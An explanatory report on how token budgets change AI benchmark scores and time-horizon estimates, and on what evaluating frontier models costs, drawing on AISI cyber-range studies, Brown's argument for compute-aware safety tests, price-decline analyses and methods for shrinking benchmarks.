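The cost of having a person do a task is proportional to the task's length. Redwood Research expects models to follow the same rule at first, at a lower price, and then to show diminishing returns, so that each further gain in time horizon costs more than the last. More capable models follow the proportional rule up to longer tasks. Where results are easy to check, returns may diminish gradually, with perhaps eight times the compute needed to double the time horizon. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 came from models following the proportional rule up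 to longer tasks, though the Olympiad result probably depended on using much more compute relative to human cost. The curves in its post are drawn from made-up data, so they illustrate the argument but aren't evidence for it. One reader proposed testing the argument by comparing how fast inference costs and time horizons double.

An evaluator can avoid the increase in tokens that comes from extra compute on a task of fixed size, but not the increase that comes from longer tasks. A week-long task needs the tokens that a week's work takes, and a run that stops early gives little evidence of whether the model could have finished. When the task size is fixed, the evaluator can choose where to stop, but needs to know how much the score would have risen with more compute.

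### What larger budgets reveal

McFadyen and her co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks. The models were released between May 2025 and March 2026. The benchmarks were TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to real software), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields), HealthBench (replies to medical conversations, graded against rubrics that physicians wrote), and FrontierMath. The researchers also reused AISI's results on two cybersecurity benchmarks, which brought the total to 12 models. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 attempted all seven benchmarks.

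Each model attempted each task five times under each set of conditions, with a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens per run (50 to 100 million on the cybersecurity tests). That is roughly 10 to 600 times the usual limit on the five main benchmarks, taking the lower end where published limits vary. When the text in a run passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary so the model could continue. The model could submit up to 999 answers. In half the runs on the main benchmarks, the software reported whether each answer was correct (on HealthBench, it gave a partial score). In the other half, it only confirmed that it had saved the answer.

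| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains are measured from the upper end of the usual budget range, so the two software benchmarks look less sensitive to budget than they are. AISI reports elsewhere that raising the budget from one to ten million tokens improved performance on them by about 25%. Most of that improvement evidently occurs below the highest published limits. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because the study used only 12 of its problems, so a gain of 11.7 points amounts to between one and two problems. The gain also varied widely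 between models.

An average gain does not show whether scores were still rising when the budget ran out. McFadyen and colleagues therefore estimated the slope at the limit from the last doubling of the budget:

$$g = \frac{y(\text{limit}) - y(\text{limit}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

Here *y* is the score and *g* is the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. A curve counted as flat if *g* was below 1. By this measure, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models tested on AISI's short cybersecurity tasks were still improving at 50 million. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the newer ones mostly kept improving.

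Newer models benefited more from large budgets, mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently. The researchers counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two separate runs solved it. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks in the analysis, and they solved those tasks more reliably on five. A small fixed budget can hide this progress, since an old model and a new one may score about the same even when the new one would score higher with a larger budget.

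Repeated submissions raised scores on every main benchmark, by 6 to 17 points. Telling the model whether it was right helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated tries added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. Whether such feedback is realistic depends on the use the test is meant to represent. A programmer's agent can run the code to see whether it works, but someone asking for a medical opinion has no such signal. The scoring was generous, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct. When the researchers scored only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

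An evaluator can also divide a budget among several shorter runs. Splitting the full budget into ten runs and counting a task as solved if any run succeeded raised the average score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro. The newest models gained least, and on FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did better with one long run than with ten short ones.

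All of these figures come from one simple scaffold, and the researchers regard them as a lower bound on what extra compute can achieve. The main experiment's nearly 24,000 runs would have used about 330 billion tokens if each had used its whole budget, but most ended early because the model found the answer or kept repeating itself. The researchers also checked how 61 publications ran these benchmarks, and found that 69% gave no token limit and 56% did not say how many times they ran each task.

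### How the budget changes the time horizon

AISI had already found signs of the same problem in March 2026, when it and the security firm Irregular reran some of their private tests with larger token budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the budget raised success rates by about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

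The post gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is an increase of 25 percentage points over about 4.6 doublings in tokens, or roughly 5.4 points per doubling. The first doubling takes 2 million extra tokens per run, while doubling from 50 million takes 50 million extra for the same 5.4 points.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July, calculated how the token budget affects time horizons on the institute's narrow cyber tasks. It defines a time horizon as the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which is stricter than METR's definition. For the best current models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. One model's estimate rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

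The token budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, AISI had previously estimated that time horizons on these tasks doubled every 4.7 months. For models released in the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper when measured at 50 million tokens. Making a trend 60% steeper would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.9 months. Someone who used the low-budget trend to set a safety deadline would therefore expect models to reach a given time horizon much later than they could.

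Raising the token budget twentyfold lengthened the frontier time horizon about sevenfold. The horizon would have grown twentyfold if models needed tokens in proportion to the length of the task and nothing else limited them, and less than threefold if each doubling took eight times the compute. The actual growth was between these two, so the extra tokens seem to have let models finish tasks that the old limit cut short, but with diminishing returns on the hardest ones.

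A low token limit can keep time horizons measurable. METR quotes AISI as saying that, without the cap of 2.5 million tokens, success rates on its tasks are so high that it cannot calculate a time horizon. If a model solves nearly every task in a test suite, its time horizon is longer than the longest task, and measuring it requires longer tasks.

### Tokens and hours of human work

To find out how many tokens a long task needs, AISI took 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks and recorded the fewest tokens with which any model had solved each one. Using the cheapest success excludes most wasted effort. Plotted against the time the task takes a skilled person, the results follow a power law:

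$$\text{tokens} \approx a \times (\text{human time})^{\beta}, \qquad \beta \approx 0.7 \text{ to } 1.0$$

A task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens if *β* = 1, and about 1.6 times as many if *β* = 0.7. In AISI's summary, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a one-week task billions.

Those round numbers rise faster than the fitted power law. With *β* = 1, an hour-long task should take 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, but going from thousands to millions is closer to a thousandfold increase. A task that takes a 40-hour working week should use at most 40 times as many tokens as an hour-long one, so if the hour-long task took 5 million tokens, the week-long one would take at most 200 million. The difference between the round numbers and the fit greatly affects the estimated cost of long tests, and AISI had not yet published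 the full analysis behind the fit.

AISI estimates that The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it when limited to fewer than 30 million tokens. On MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs, a recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would have taken an engineer weeks. The table applies both kinds of estimate to a suite of 100 week-long tasks, each run once on a model that does as much arithmetic per token as Kimi K3.

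| Basis for the estimate | Tokens per run | Tokens for the suite | FLOP for the suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, scaled to 40 hours with *β* = 0.7 | 49 million | 4.9 billion | 1.0 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| The Last Ones, scaled to 40 hours with *β* = 1 | 60 million | 6 billion | 1.3 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| AISI's round figure, taken as 1 billion | 1 billion | 100 billion | 2.1 × 10<sup>22</sup> |

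On the highest estimate, these 100 tests take 100 billion tokens, 100 times as many as a thousand tests of a million tokens each. Running every task five times, as McFadyen and colleagues did, brings the total to 500 billion tokens and about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, or about 1/5,000 of the compute used to train Grok 4. The most expensive run in AISI's March study cost just under $60. If it used its full 50 million tokens, the price was about $1.20 per million, and 500 billion tokens would cost around $600,000. Larger samples soon become impractical, since showing that fewer than 1% of such runs fail would take 300 runs without a failure.

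These estimates may be too high because the token counts include input, much of which a server can cache. But they are based on the successful run that used the fewest tokens across all models, so they may also be too low. An ordinary run would use more, and a failed run can use up the whole budget.

The power law has other weaknesses. AISI has tested it only on cybersecurity and software, where people do much of the work by typing text that a model can also write, and it acknowledges that individual tasks vary widely around the trend. The data also leave out every task that no model solved. A run limited to 50 million tokens cannot solve a task that needs 200 million, so the longest tasks in the data are mainly those that needed relatively few tokens. That could make the fitted exponent too low and might explain part of the mismatch with the round numbers.

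Over a narrower range of tasks, human time is a poor guide to token use. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared the tokens agents used on coding problems with experts' estimates of how long each would take a developer. The rank correlation was 0.32, on a scale where 1 means the two orders are identical. Of the problems rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% took more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. The power law can hold from minutes to days and still predict poorly how many tokens a particular half-hour task will use. An evaluator could use it to budget for a whole suite, but not to set a limit for each task.

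### Tests that stay short or cheap

Scores on some benchmarks barely improve with a larger budget. On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra compute helps most when a model can search, use tools and check its work, and a model answering a medical question without tools has nothing to check its answer against. They also acknowledge that the scaffold or the judging model may have limited the scores. Splitting the budget into ten runs did raise the share of conversations with at least one good reply from 50% to 78%, but identifying the good reply requires the physicians' rubric, which a patient doesn't have.

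Forecasting shows a similar limit. *FutureSim* (2026), which tests agents by replaying past world events, ran GPT-5.5 at all five of its reasoning settings. Accuracy improved up to the second-highest setting but not beyond it.

Newer models can also need fewer tokens for the same result. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog post about Epoch AI's data, reports that o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27% on a set of university-level mathematics problems in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 at its low setting matched that score with 5 million. In the AISI study, newer models used significantly fewer output tokens on four of six benchmarks, counting only the tasks they could solve. The other two, FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, showed no clear change.

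This lowers the cost of repeating an old test but not necessarily the cost of testing frontier models, because evaluators move on to harder tasks once a model solves the old ones. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, finds that the largest useful token budget has grown over time, while the gain per token shows no consistent trend. Progress is also uneven. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

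Even very long tests can be cheap to run. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers the institute's hardest simulated company network, which has stronger defences than The Last Ones. With safeguards disabled, both models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports median run times of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, with median costs of $168 and $429 respectively.

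At the median price, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs would cost about $2,000 in total. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network, which must have cost far more. Runs at AISI's 50-million-token limit were cheaper, averaging about $10 each in the March study. Almost any evaluator can therefore afford a single long run, but testing becomes expensive because it requires many different long tasks and several runs of each.

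### Measuring at small budgets and projecting upward

An evaluator might avoid the most expensive runs by testing a model at several small budgets and extrapolating to larger ones. Brown argued for this in a June 2026 interview on the No Priors podcast, *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*. With GPT-3, he said, $10 million of inference compute would have achieved little more than $10 did, so evaluators could run a model until its score stopped rising. Current models can keep improving for weeks on some benchmarks, so running them that long is impractical, and a single score depends as much on the evaluator's budget as on the model.

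Brown's main example is GPT-5.5. Its published scores were only a few points higher than GPT-5.4's, and people were sceptical until they tried it. The comparison did not account for GPT-5.4's much longer thinking time at its highest setting. Brown says GPT-5.5 was far better at equal compute. He wants developers to state a budget with every score or plot the score against compute.

The argument is more pressing for safety tests. Brown says tests for catastrophic misuse usually have budgets below $100, while a determined state could easily spend $10 million. Developers' safety policies mostly don't specify the budget at which a model must be found safe. In the conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown proposes revising these policies to account for realistic high-compute use. Falling prices strengthen his case, since he expects that a capability costing $1 million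 today might cost $100 next year.

The best support for projection is the smoothness of the measured curves. AISI's success rates rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of tokens, and Brown points out that the improvement over 100 million tokens is gradual. This smoothness holds for averages over many tasks, but success on a single task can appear abruptly. No model finished The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens, for example, so runs limited to 3 million would have shown no completions. An evaluator would have to project from partial progress, which The Last Ones allows because it is scored in 32 steps.

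The success rate cannot keep rising in a straight line across the whole range in Brown's example, from $100 to $10 million. The model that goes from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million gains about 18 percentage points per tenfold increase. Brown's range covers five tenfold increases, so if the model scored 30% at $100, the same trend would put it at about 120% at $10 million.

*EdgeBench* (2026) fits agents' improvement over time with a log-sigmoid, a curve that rises slowly, then steeply, and levels off at a ceiling when plotted against the logarithm of time. A simple curve with this shape, applied to tokens, is

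$$s(x) = \frac{L}{1 + (x_0/x)^k}$$

where *x* is the budget, *L* the ceiling, *x*<sub>0</sub> the budget at which the score is half the ceiling, and *k* the steepness. When *x* is far below *x*<sub>0</sub>, this is close to *L*(*x*/*x*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>*k*</sup>, and a high ceiling far away looks the same as a low ceiling nearby. Take *k* = 1. A model with a ceiling of 40% and a midpoint of 100 million tokens scores 3.6% at 10 million. One with a ceiling of 80% and a midpoint of 200 million scores 3.8%. It would take tens of thousands of runs to tell them apart, but with 10 billion tokens they would score about 40% and 78%. Projection is much safer once the curve has visibly begun to bend, which may require some of the expensive runs that it was meant to replace.

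Measurements of long runs show such bending. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems, such as making a program run faster, where every submission receives a numerical score. Scores on different problems aren't comparable, so the researchers converted them into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. A result rated 400 points above another has ten-to-one odds of beating it.

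This scale has a useful property. Suppose one agent takes the best of *n* independent attempts and another the best of *m*, all equally good on average. Each of the *n* + *m* attempts is equally likely to be the best overall, so the odds in favour of the first agent are *n* to *m*, and its lead is

$$400 \log_{10}\frac{n}{m}$$

Repeatedly starting from scratch therefore gains exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, whatever the problem. Several agents beat that rate at first because they built on their earlier work within the run. By the largest budgets, all four had fallen below it in the pooled results, although their solutions were still improving. Extrapolating from the early rate would have overestimated their performance at those budgets. The best human contestants on some of the same programming problems kept improving for days and overtook the agents, which fits Redwood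 Research's expectation that models level off before people do.

If runs are independent, an evaluator can project the results of many runs with little more than the arithmetic of repeated tries, but has to do it separately for each task. A model that succeeds in 2% of runs on average might solve every task occasionally, or it might always solve one task in 50 and never solve the others. In the second case, more runs would add nothing. The projection also describes only what many short runs can do, and the newest models in McFadyen's study often got more from one long run.

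Measuring the curve partway through a long run can also mislead, because an agent that expects a week may plan differently from one that expects an hour, and so have a different score at the one-hour mark. METR recommends telling agents their budget in advance but says it is unclear how large the effect is. It adds that a fixed-budget score is good enough when the curve levels off early, so evaluators don't need to project the curve for a benchmark like HealthBench.

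Projection is still largely untested for dangerous capabilities. Brown said in June that there had been little research on it, and AISI lists the use of cheaper runs to estimate high-budget performance as an open question. The institute is developing forecasting methods and a "minimum informative budget", the point at which more compute no longer lets a model complete new tasks. A direct test would be to take runs that have already reached 50 or 100 million tokens, fit curves to the first 5 million, and compare the predictions with the actual results. Even a good result would apply only to the models tested. If each generation makes productive use of larger budgets than the last, a curve shape based on older models will tend to underestimate the next generation's ceiling.

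## What evaluations have cost in money

Since 2022, several groups have published what they paid to evaluate language models. These costs are hard to compare because an evaluation can involve a model answering exam questions or an agent trying to reproduce 20 research papers.

### From exam questions to research papers

Stanford researchers released HELM, a suite of 42 kinds of text task, in 2022 and tested 30 models on it. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey of benchmark costs, reports that testing one model cost between $85 and $10,926. The cheapest to test was an OpenAI model for writing code, and the most expensive was AI21's J1-Jumbo, which has 178 billion parameters. Open models each took 540 to 4,200 hours of chip time. Testing all 30 models cost roughly $100,000.

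Reasoning models made the number of tokens matter much more to the cost of an evaluation. In early 2025, Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, ran each new model on seven popular benchmarks. *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the seven benchmarks cost $109 for GPT-4o and $2,767 for OpenAI's reasoning model o1. o1 wrote eight times as many tokens (44 million against 5.5 million), and each token cost about three times as much. Artificial Analysis spent around $5,200 on 12 reasoning models, an average of about $430 each, and an average of under $30 each on more than 80 non-reasoning models.

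Testing Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was about 150 times as expensive as testing Gemini 2.0 Flash, according to The Decoder's *Gemini Flash 2.5 becomes 150 times more expensive for reasoning tasks*. The newer model used 17 times as many tokens, and Google charged $3.50 per million output tokens with reasoning, compared with $0.40 for the older model.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) gives the largest public account of what it costs to evaluate agents. It covers 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000 in total, an average of $1.84 each, but few cost close to that average. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026), which analysed the leaderboard's data, reports that the cost per task on a set of software repairs ranged from $0.08 with DeepSeek R1 to $32 with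 Claude Opus 4.1 at high reasoning effort.

Spending more often did not improve accuracy. On a benchmark of 300 web tasks, running Claude Sonnet 4 in one scaffold cost $1,577 and running GPT-5 in another cost $171, but their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. In 21 of 36 comparisons, more reasoning effort produced equal or lower accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues also had to discard the results of an expensive set of customer-service runs after finishing them, because they discovered that the scaffold's worked examples contained actual test questions.

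*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a much longer job, replicating 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The grading rubrics contain 8,316 criteria, and an expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt. OpenAI's o3-mini can grade an attempt for about $66. Hugging Face puts the cost of running an o1 agent at $400 per paper, so 20 papers cost $8,000 to attempt and $1,320 to grade. Renting a chip for each attempt adds a few hundred dollars, which gives the usual figure of about $9,500 per agent. Grading by hand would cost $40,000, at 20 hours per paper and $100 an hour.

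The table shows how the cost per task rises with task length. The first three rows are Ndzomga's medians over many agents, and the last two are Hugging Face's estimates for agents built on early OpenAI reasoning models, so only the large differences are meaningful.

| Benchmark | One evaluation of one agent | Cost | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| USACO | 307 programming-contest problems | $56 | $0.18 |
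| GAIA | 165 questions for a general assistant | $140 | $0.85 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software repairs | $163 | $3.26 |
| MLE-bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 | $73 |
| PaperBench | 20 papers to replicate | about $9,500 | $475 |

MLE-bench is expensive partly because the agent trains its own models, for up to 24 hours per competition. Some scientific benchmarks consist entirely of training models. To evaluate one network design on The Well, a collection of 16 physics and biology datasets, a researcher trains it on each dataset at five settings. The 80 training runs take 12 hours each on an H100 chip and cost about $2,400 in total. The full evaluation takes 80 times as much compute as training one network, whereas a large test suite for a frontier language model takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the model.

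The most recent cost figures from Artificial Analysis are for its Intelligence Index, a collection of tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compares the cost of running the full index on Kimi K3 and its rivals in mid-2026. It cost $2,437 for Kimi K3, $3,443 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $3,753 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $5,631 for Claude Fable 5. Two slightly weaker models, Grok 4.5 and GLM-5.2, cost $640 and $712. Kimi K3 generated about 130 million tokens, twice the median for other models, and at $15 per million these account for about $1,950 of its cost. It generated three times as many tokens as o1 did in 2025, at about a quarter of the price per token, so the two models cost almost the same to test.

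Some models just below the frontier are much cheaper. In a chart that Willison reproduces, DeepSeek V4 Flash costs about $0.028 per index task, while every model that scores higher costs between $0.40 and $3.

### What repeats add to the bill

Most of these prices buy one attempt at each task. To measure consistency, some evaluators run every task eight times and count it as solved only if all eight attempts succeed. For the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, that would mean

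$$8 \times \$40{,}000 = \$320{,}000$$

and 173,840 runs instead of 21,730. For PaperBench, it would raise the cost of evaluating a single agent to about $76,000. According to Hugging Face, the leaderboard's team has paused evaluations of new models to work on reliability.

Paying for repeated attempts may add little precision to the average score. If an agent solves half of 50 tasks, with one attempt at each, its score has a standard error of about seven percentage points. Eight attempts per task cut that to 2.5 points if the agent has an even chance of success on every attempt, but leave it at seven if the agent always solves the same 25 tasks. Running 400 different tasks once each would cost the same and reduce the error to 2.5 points in both cases, but someone would first have to write 350 more tasks.

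### The falling price of a fixed score

An old result gets cheaper to reproduce every year. To measure how fast, Gundlach and colleagues multiplied Epoch AI's token counts for three benchmarks by the lowest token prices on archived Artificial Analysis pages from April 2024 to November 2025. The benchmarks were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (software repairs). They counted each change in a model's price as a new data point. GPQA Diamond had 138 points from 93 models, but SWE-bench Verified had only 21 points from 19 models.

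They then fitted

$$\log(\text{price}_{it}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\ln\!\left(\frac{y_i}{1-y_i}\right) + \beta_2 t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where price is the cost of running the benchmark on model *i* at time *t*, and *y*<sub>*i*</sub> is the model's score as a fraction. The logarithm of *y*/(1 − *y*) stretches the scale near 0 and 100%, where a further point is harder to gain. The coefficient *β*<sub>2</sub> then measures how fast the price falls among models with the same score. For the main estimate, they dropped any model that an earlier one had already beaten on both score and price.

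The price of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold on the mathematics test (5.3 to 25.9). The paper summarises these rates as roughly five- to tenfold. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified is 4.7-fold, but it rests on only 13 points and has an interval of 0.7 to 32, so prices might not have fallen at all. Including the dominated models lowers the three rates to 3.8, 7.0 and 1.6.

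To find out how much of the fall came from better technology, the researchers looked separately at open-weight models, because competition between hosts should keep their prices close to costs. On GPQA Diamond, these prices fell 4.6-fold a year. Chips account for about 1.4-fold of that, leaving roughly threefold a year for better algorithms.

Epoch AI's newer estimate is higher. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents per question with a version of OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for 0.04 cents per question.

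The price in that example fell much faster than 13-fold a year because the example starts when the score was new. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a newly reached score falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Gundlach's data show a similar pattern, with prices falling 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. Any single rate therefore averages over scores of different ages, which may explain some of the disagreement between the two studies. An older Epoch AI analysis found rates from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, but it tracked the price per token and so did not count the extra tokens that newer models write.

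One reader, Nils Lehr, objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so falling prices may partly reflect investors' subsidies. The open-weight figures can't rule this out, but they are some evidence against it, since hosts competing to serve someone else's model have less reason to subsidise it.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives more reason for caution. It estimates a price index for the whole market, instead of following the cheapest model, from 21,024 list prices and a capability scale fitted to thousands of benchmark scores. At constant capability, the price per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (95% interval roughly 10% to 59%), whereas a 13-fold fall would be 92%. Zhu's data do not establish any decline in the price of a completed task, though they include too few of the cheapest models to test Epoch AI's result.

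Zhu also tracked the price of each model after its release and found that it fell by only about 7% a year. The much steeper declines come from new models that match an old score for less money, and customers can benefit by switching to them. The price of an existing model matters most to evaluators, because they cannot switch to a cheaper one when they have to find out how a particular model behaves, and waiting a year saves them very little.

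### The rising price of a record score

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running each benchmark's record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because record-setting models were larger and wrote longer reasoning. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task on one reasoning test with o3 at its highest setting. When the researchers held the cost of running the benchmark fixed, scores on GPQA Diamond improved about half as fast.

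The 3- to 18-fold figure is based on very few models. A model enters the series only when it sets a record, so the frontier samples contain seven data points for GPQA Diamond and five for each of the other benchmarks. One unusually expensive model near the end of the series can greatly change the slope.

The Artificial Analysis bills suggest a slower rise. Evaluating o1 cost $2,767, and evaluating Claude Fable 5, which came about a year and a half later, cost $5,631. If costs had tripled each year, the second bill would have been about $14,000. If they had grown 18-fold each year, it would have been over $200,000. The comparison is rough because the company changed its tests between the two evaluations. Still, there is much stronger evidence that costs are rising than there is for how fast.

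The two trends are compatible because one tracks the price of a fixed score and the other tracks the price of the record score. For example, if the record-holding model on a benchmark costs $1,000 to run, and the price of any fixed score falls tenfold a year while the price of the record score rises fivefold, then a year later it would cost $100 to match the old record and $5,000 to run the new record-holder.

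| Score | Cost this year | Cost next year | Cost in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (this year's record) | $1,000 | $100 | $10 |
| 80% (next year's record) | out of reach | $5,000 | $500 |
| 90% (the record in two years) | out of reach | out of reach | $25,000 |

The cost in each row falls tenfold a year, but the cost of testing the best model available rises from $1,000 to $5,000 to $25,000. In the second year, the new record costs 50 times as much as the old one costs by then. The cost of testing the best model can keep rising only while developers find ways to turn that much extra computation into higher scores.

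In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier concludes that a capability is expensive when it first appears at the frontier but soon becomes cheap enough for nearly anyone. In the example, a group that saves $25,000 by skipping the last test would learn about the new capability when it costs $2,500, and a year later it would cost $250. If the capability is dangerous, the expensive test gives people time to prepare. If costs fall 75-fold a year, Epoch AI's initial rate, an attack that takes $100,000 of computation today would take about $1,300 next year. Cottier thinks that thorough and timely testing might cost millions of dollars a year.

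His argument assumes that real capabilities get cheaper as fast as benchmark scores do. Another of Roodman and Bye's readers doubted this because completing real work also takes retries, checking and a person to approve the result, and none of those costs falls 13-fold a year. That objection is strong for a business that needs reliable output, but weaker for a misuser who can tolerate many failures.

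### Asking fewer questions

Evaluators can cut costs by running only part of a benchmark. According to Hugging Face, Perlitz and colleagues found that HELM gave nearly the same ranking of models with 100 to 200 times less compute. Their procedure, Flash-HELM, first runs every model on a small sample, then uses more compute only on the models near the top, where a finer comparison is useful.

Another method, tinyBenchmarks, shrinks a general-knowledge exam from 14,000 questions to 100 and estimates the full score with an error of about 2%. A random sample of 100 questions would do worse, with a standard error of up to five percentage points. The improvement comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests. In a common version, the chance that a model with ability *θ* answers a question correctly is

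$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - d)}}$$

where *d* is the question's difficulty and *a* its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Answers from many earlier models are enough to estimate *a* and *d* for every question. A new model then answers the 100 chosen questions, the evaluator finds the *θ* that best fits those answers, and the formula fills in the other 13,900.

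Some questions give much more information about a model's ability than others. With *a* = 1, the information from one answer is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's chance of answering correctly. This is 0.25 for a question the model has an even chance of getting right and about 0.02 for one it gets right 98% of the time, so one question of the first kind gives as much information as nearly 13 of the second.

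Ndzomga applied the idea to eight agent benchmarks, keeping only the tasks that 30–70% of earlier attempts had solved. On seven of them, this removed 44–70% of the tasks, which would make a run 1.8 to 3.3 times cheaper if every task costs about the same. Hugging Face rounds the saving to 2–3.5 times. The rule did not work on the eighth, SciCode, where only four of the 65 tasks were suitable. The best selection methods put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order, even on scaffolds that were not used to choose the tasks.

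Agent benchmarks can't be cut nearly as much, mainly because they start small. Cutting a benchmark from 14,000 questions to 100 reduces it by a factor of 140, but a typical agent benchmark has only 50 to 300 tasks. Results are also noisier, and changing the scaffold can change which tasks an agent solves, so each benchmark needs a reasonable number of tasks to produce a stable ranking. The rule also requires pass rates, which means first running five to ten agents on the full benchmark. Leaving out half the tasks doesn't shorten the others, which are still long runs. Where the test consists of training a model, as with The Well, nobody has found a general way to sample less.

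Starace and colleagues made a lighter version of PaperBench that checks the agent's code without running it. This lowers the cost of grading from $66 to about $10 per paper, and the cost of the whole evaluation to about $4,200. But o1's scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48, so the lighter version is a poor substitute for the full one.

All these methods aim to preserve rankings or average scores, neither of which measures rare failures well. If a model passes all 14,000 questions of a test, the rule of three puts its failure rate below about 0.02%. If it passes all 100 questions of a shorter test, the bound is 3%. Cutting the test by a factor of 140 raises the bound by the same factor, however well the 100 questions rank the models. Item response theory doesn't solve this, because it predicts the missing answers from general ability, so a model with one strange defect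 gets the same predictions as any other model of equal ability.

Choosing tasks of medium difficulty makes this worse. It excludes a task that agents complete 999 times out of 1,000, because such a task gives almost no information about ability, although the one failure may be what a safety evaluator is looking for. It also excludes tasks that almost no agent can do yet, which are the ones that would reveal a new dangerous capability. Ndzomga recommends a full run after any large jump in capability and advises against the method when an evaluator needs to know an agent's absolute ability.

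Capability estimates can rank models almost perfectly and still badly distort the distances between them. Zhu removed six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data and re-estimated every model's capability. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.998 with the old one, but under two of three statistical methods, the estimated annual fall in log price shrank by 0.40 to 0.51, compared with a main estimate of 0.51.

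### Paying for a result once

Much of the spending goes on results that somebody else already has. After a developer tests a model, academics, auditors and journalists pay to run overlapping tests, because the published result is usually a single number that leaves out the scaffold, the prompts and the individual answers. Hugging Face promotes Every Eval Ever, a shared format for complete results with converters for popular testing software. It argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shrinking benchmarks combined. That seems overstated, since using a result twice halves its cost and Ndzomga's rule saves at least as much on most agent benchmarks. An evaluator can save more by combining the two, because the savings multiply.

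Shared results can also support new research. Ndzomga could study which tasks to drop only because two leaderboards publish every agent's result on every task. Kapoor and colleagues released the complete logs of their runs, about 2.5 billion tokens, so anyone can search them for new kinds of misbehaviour without paying for another run.

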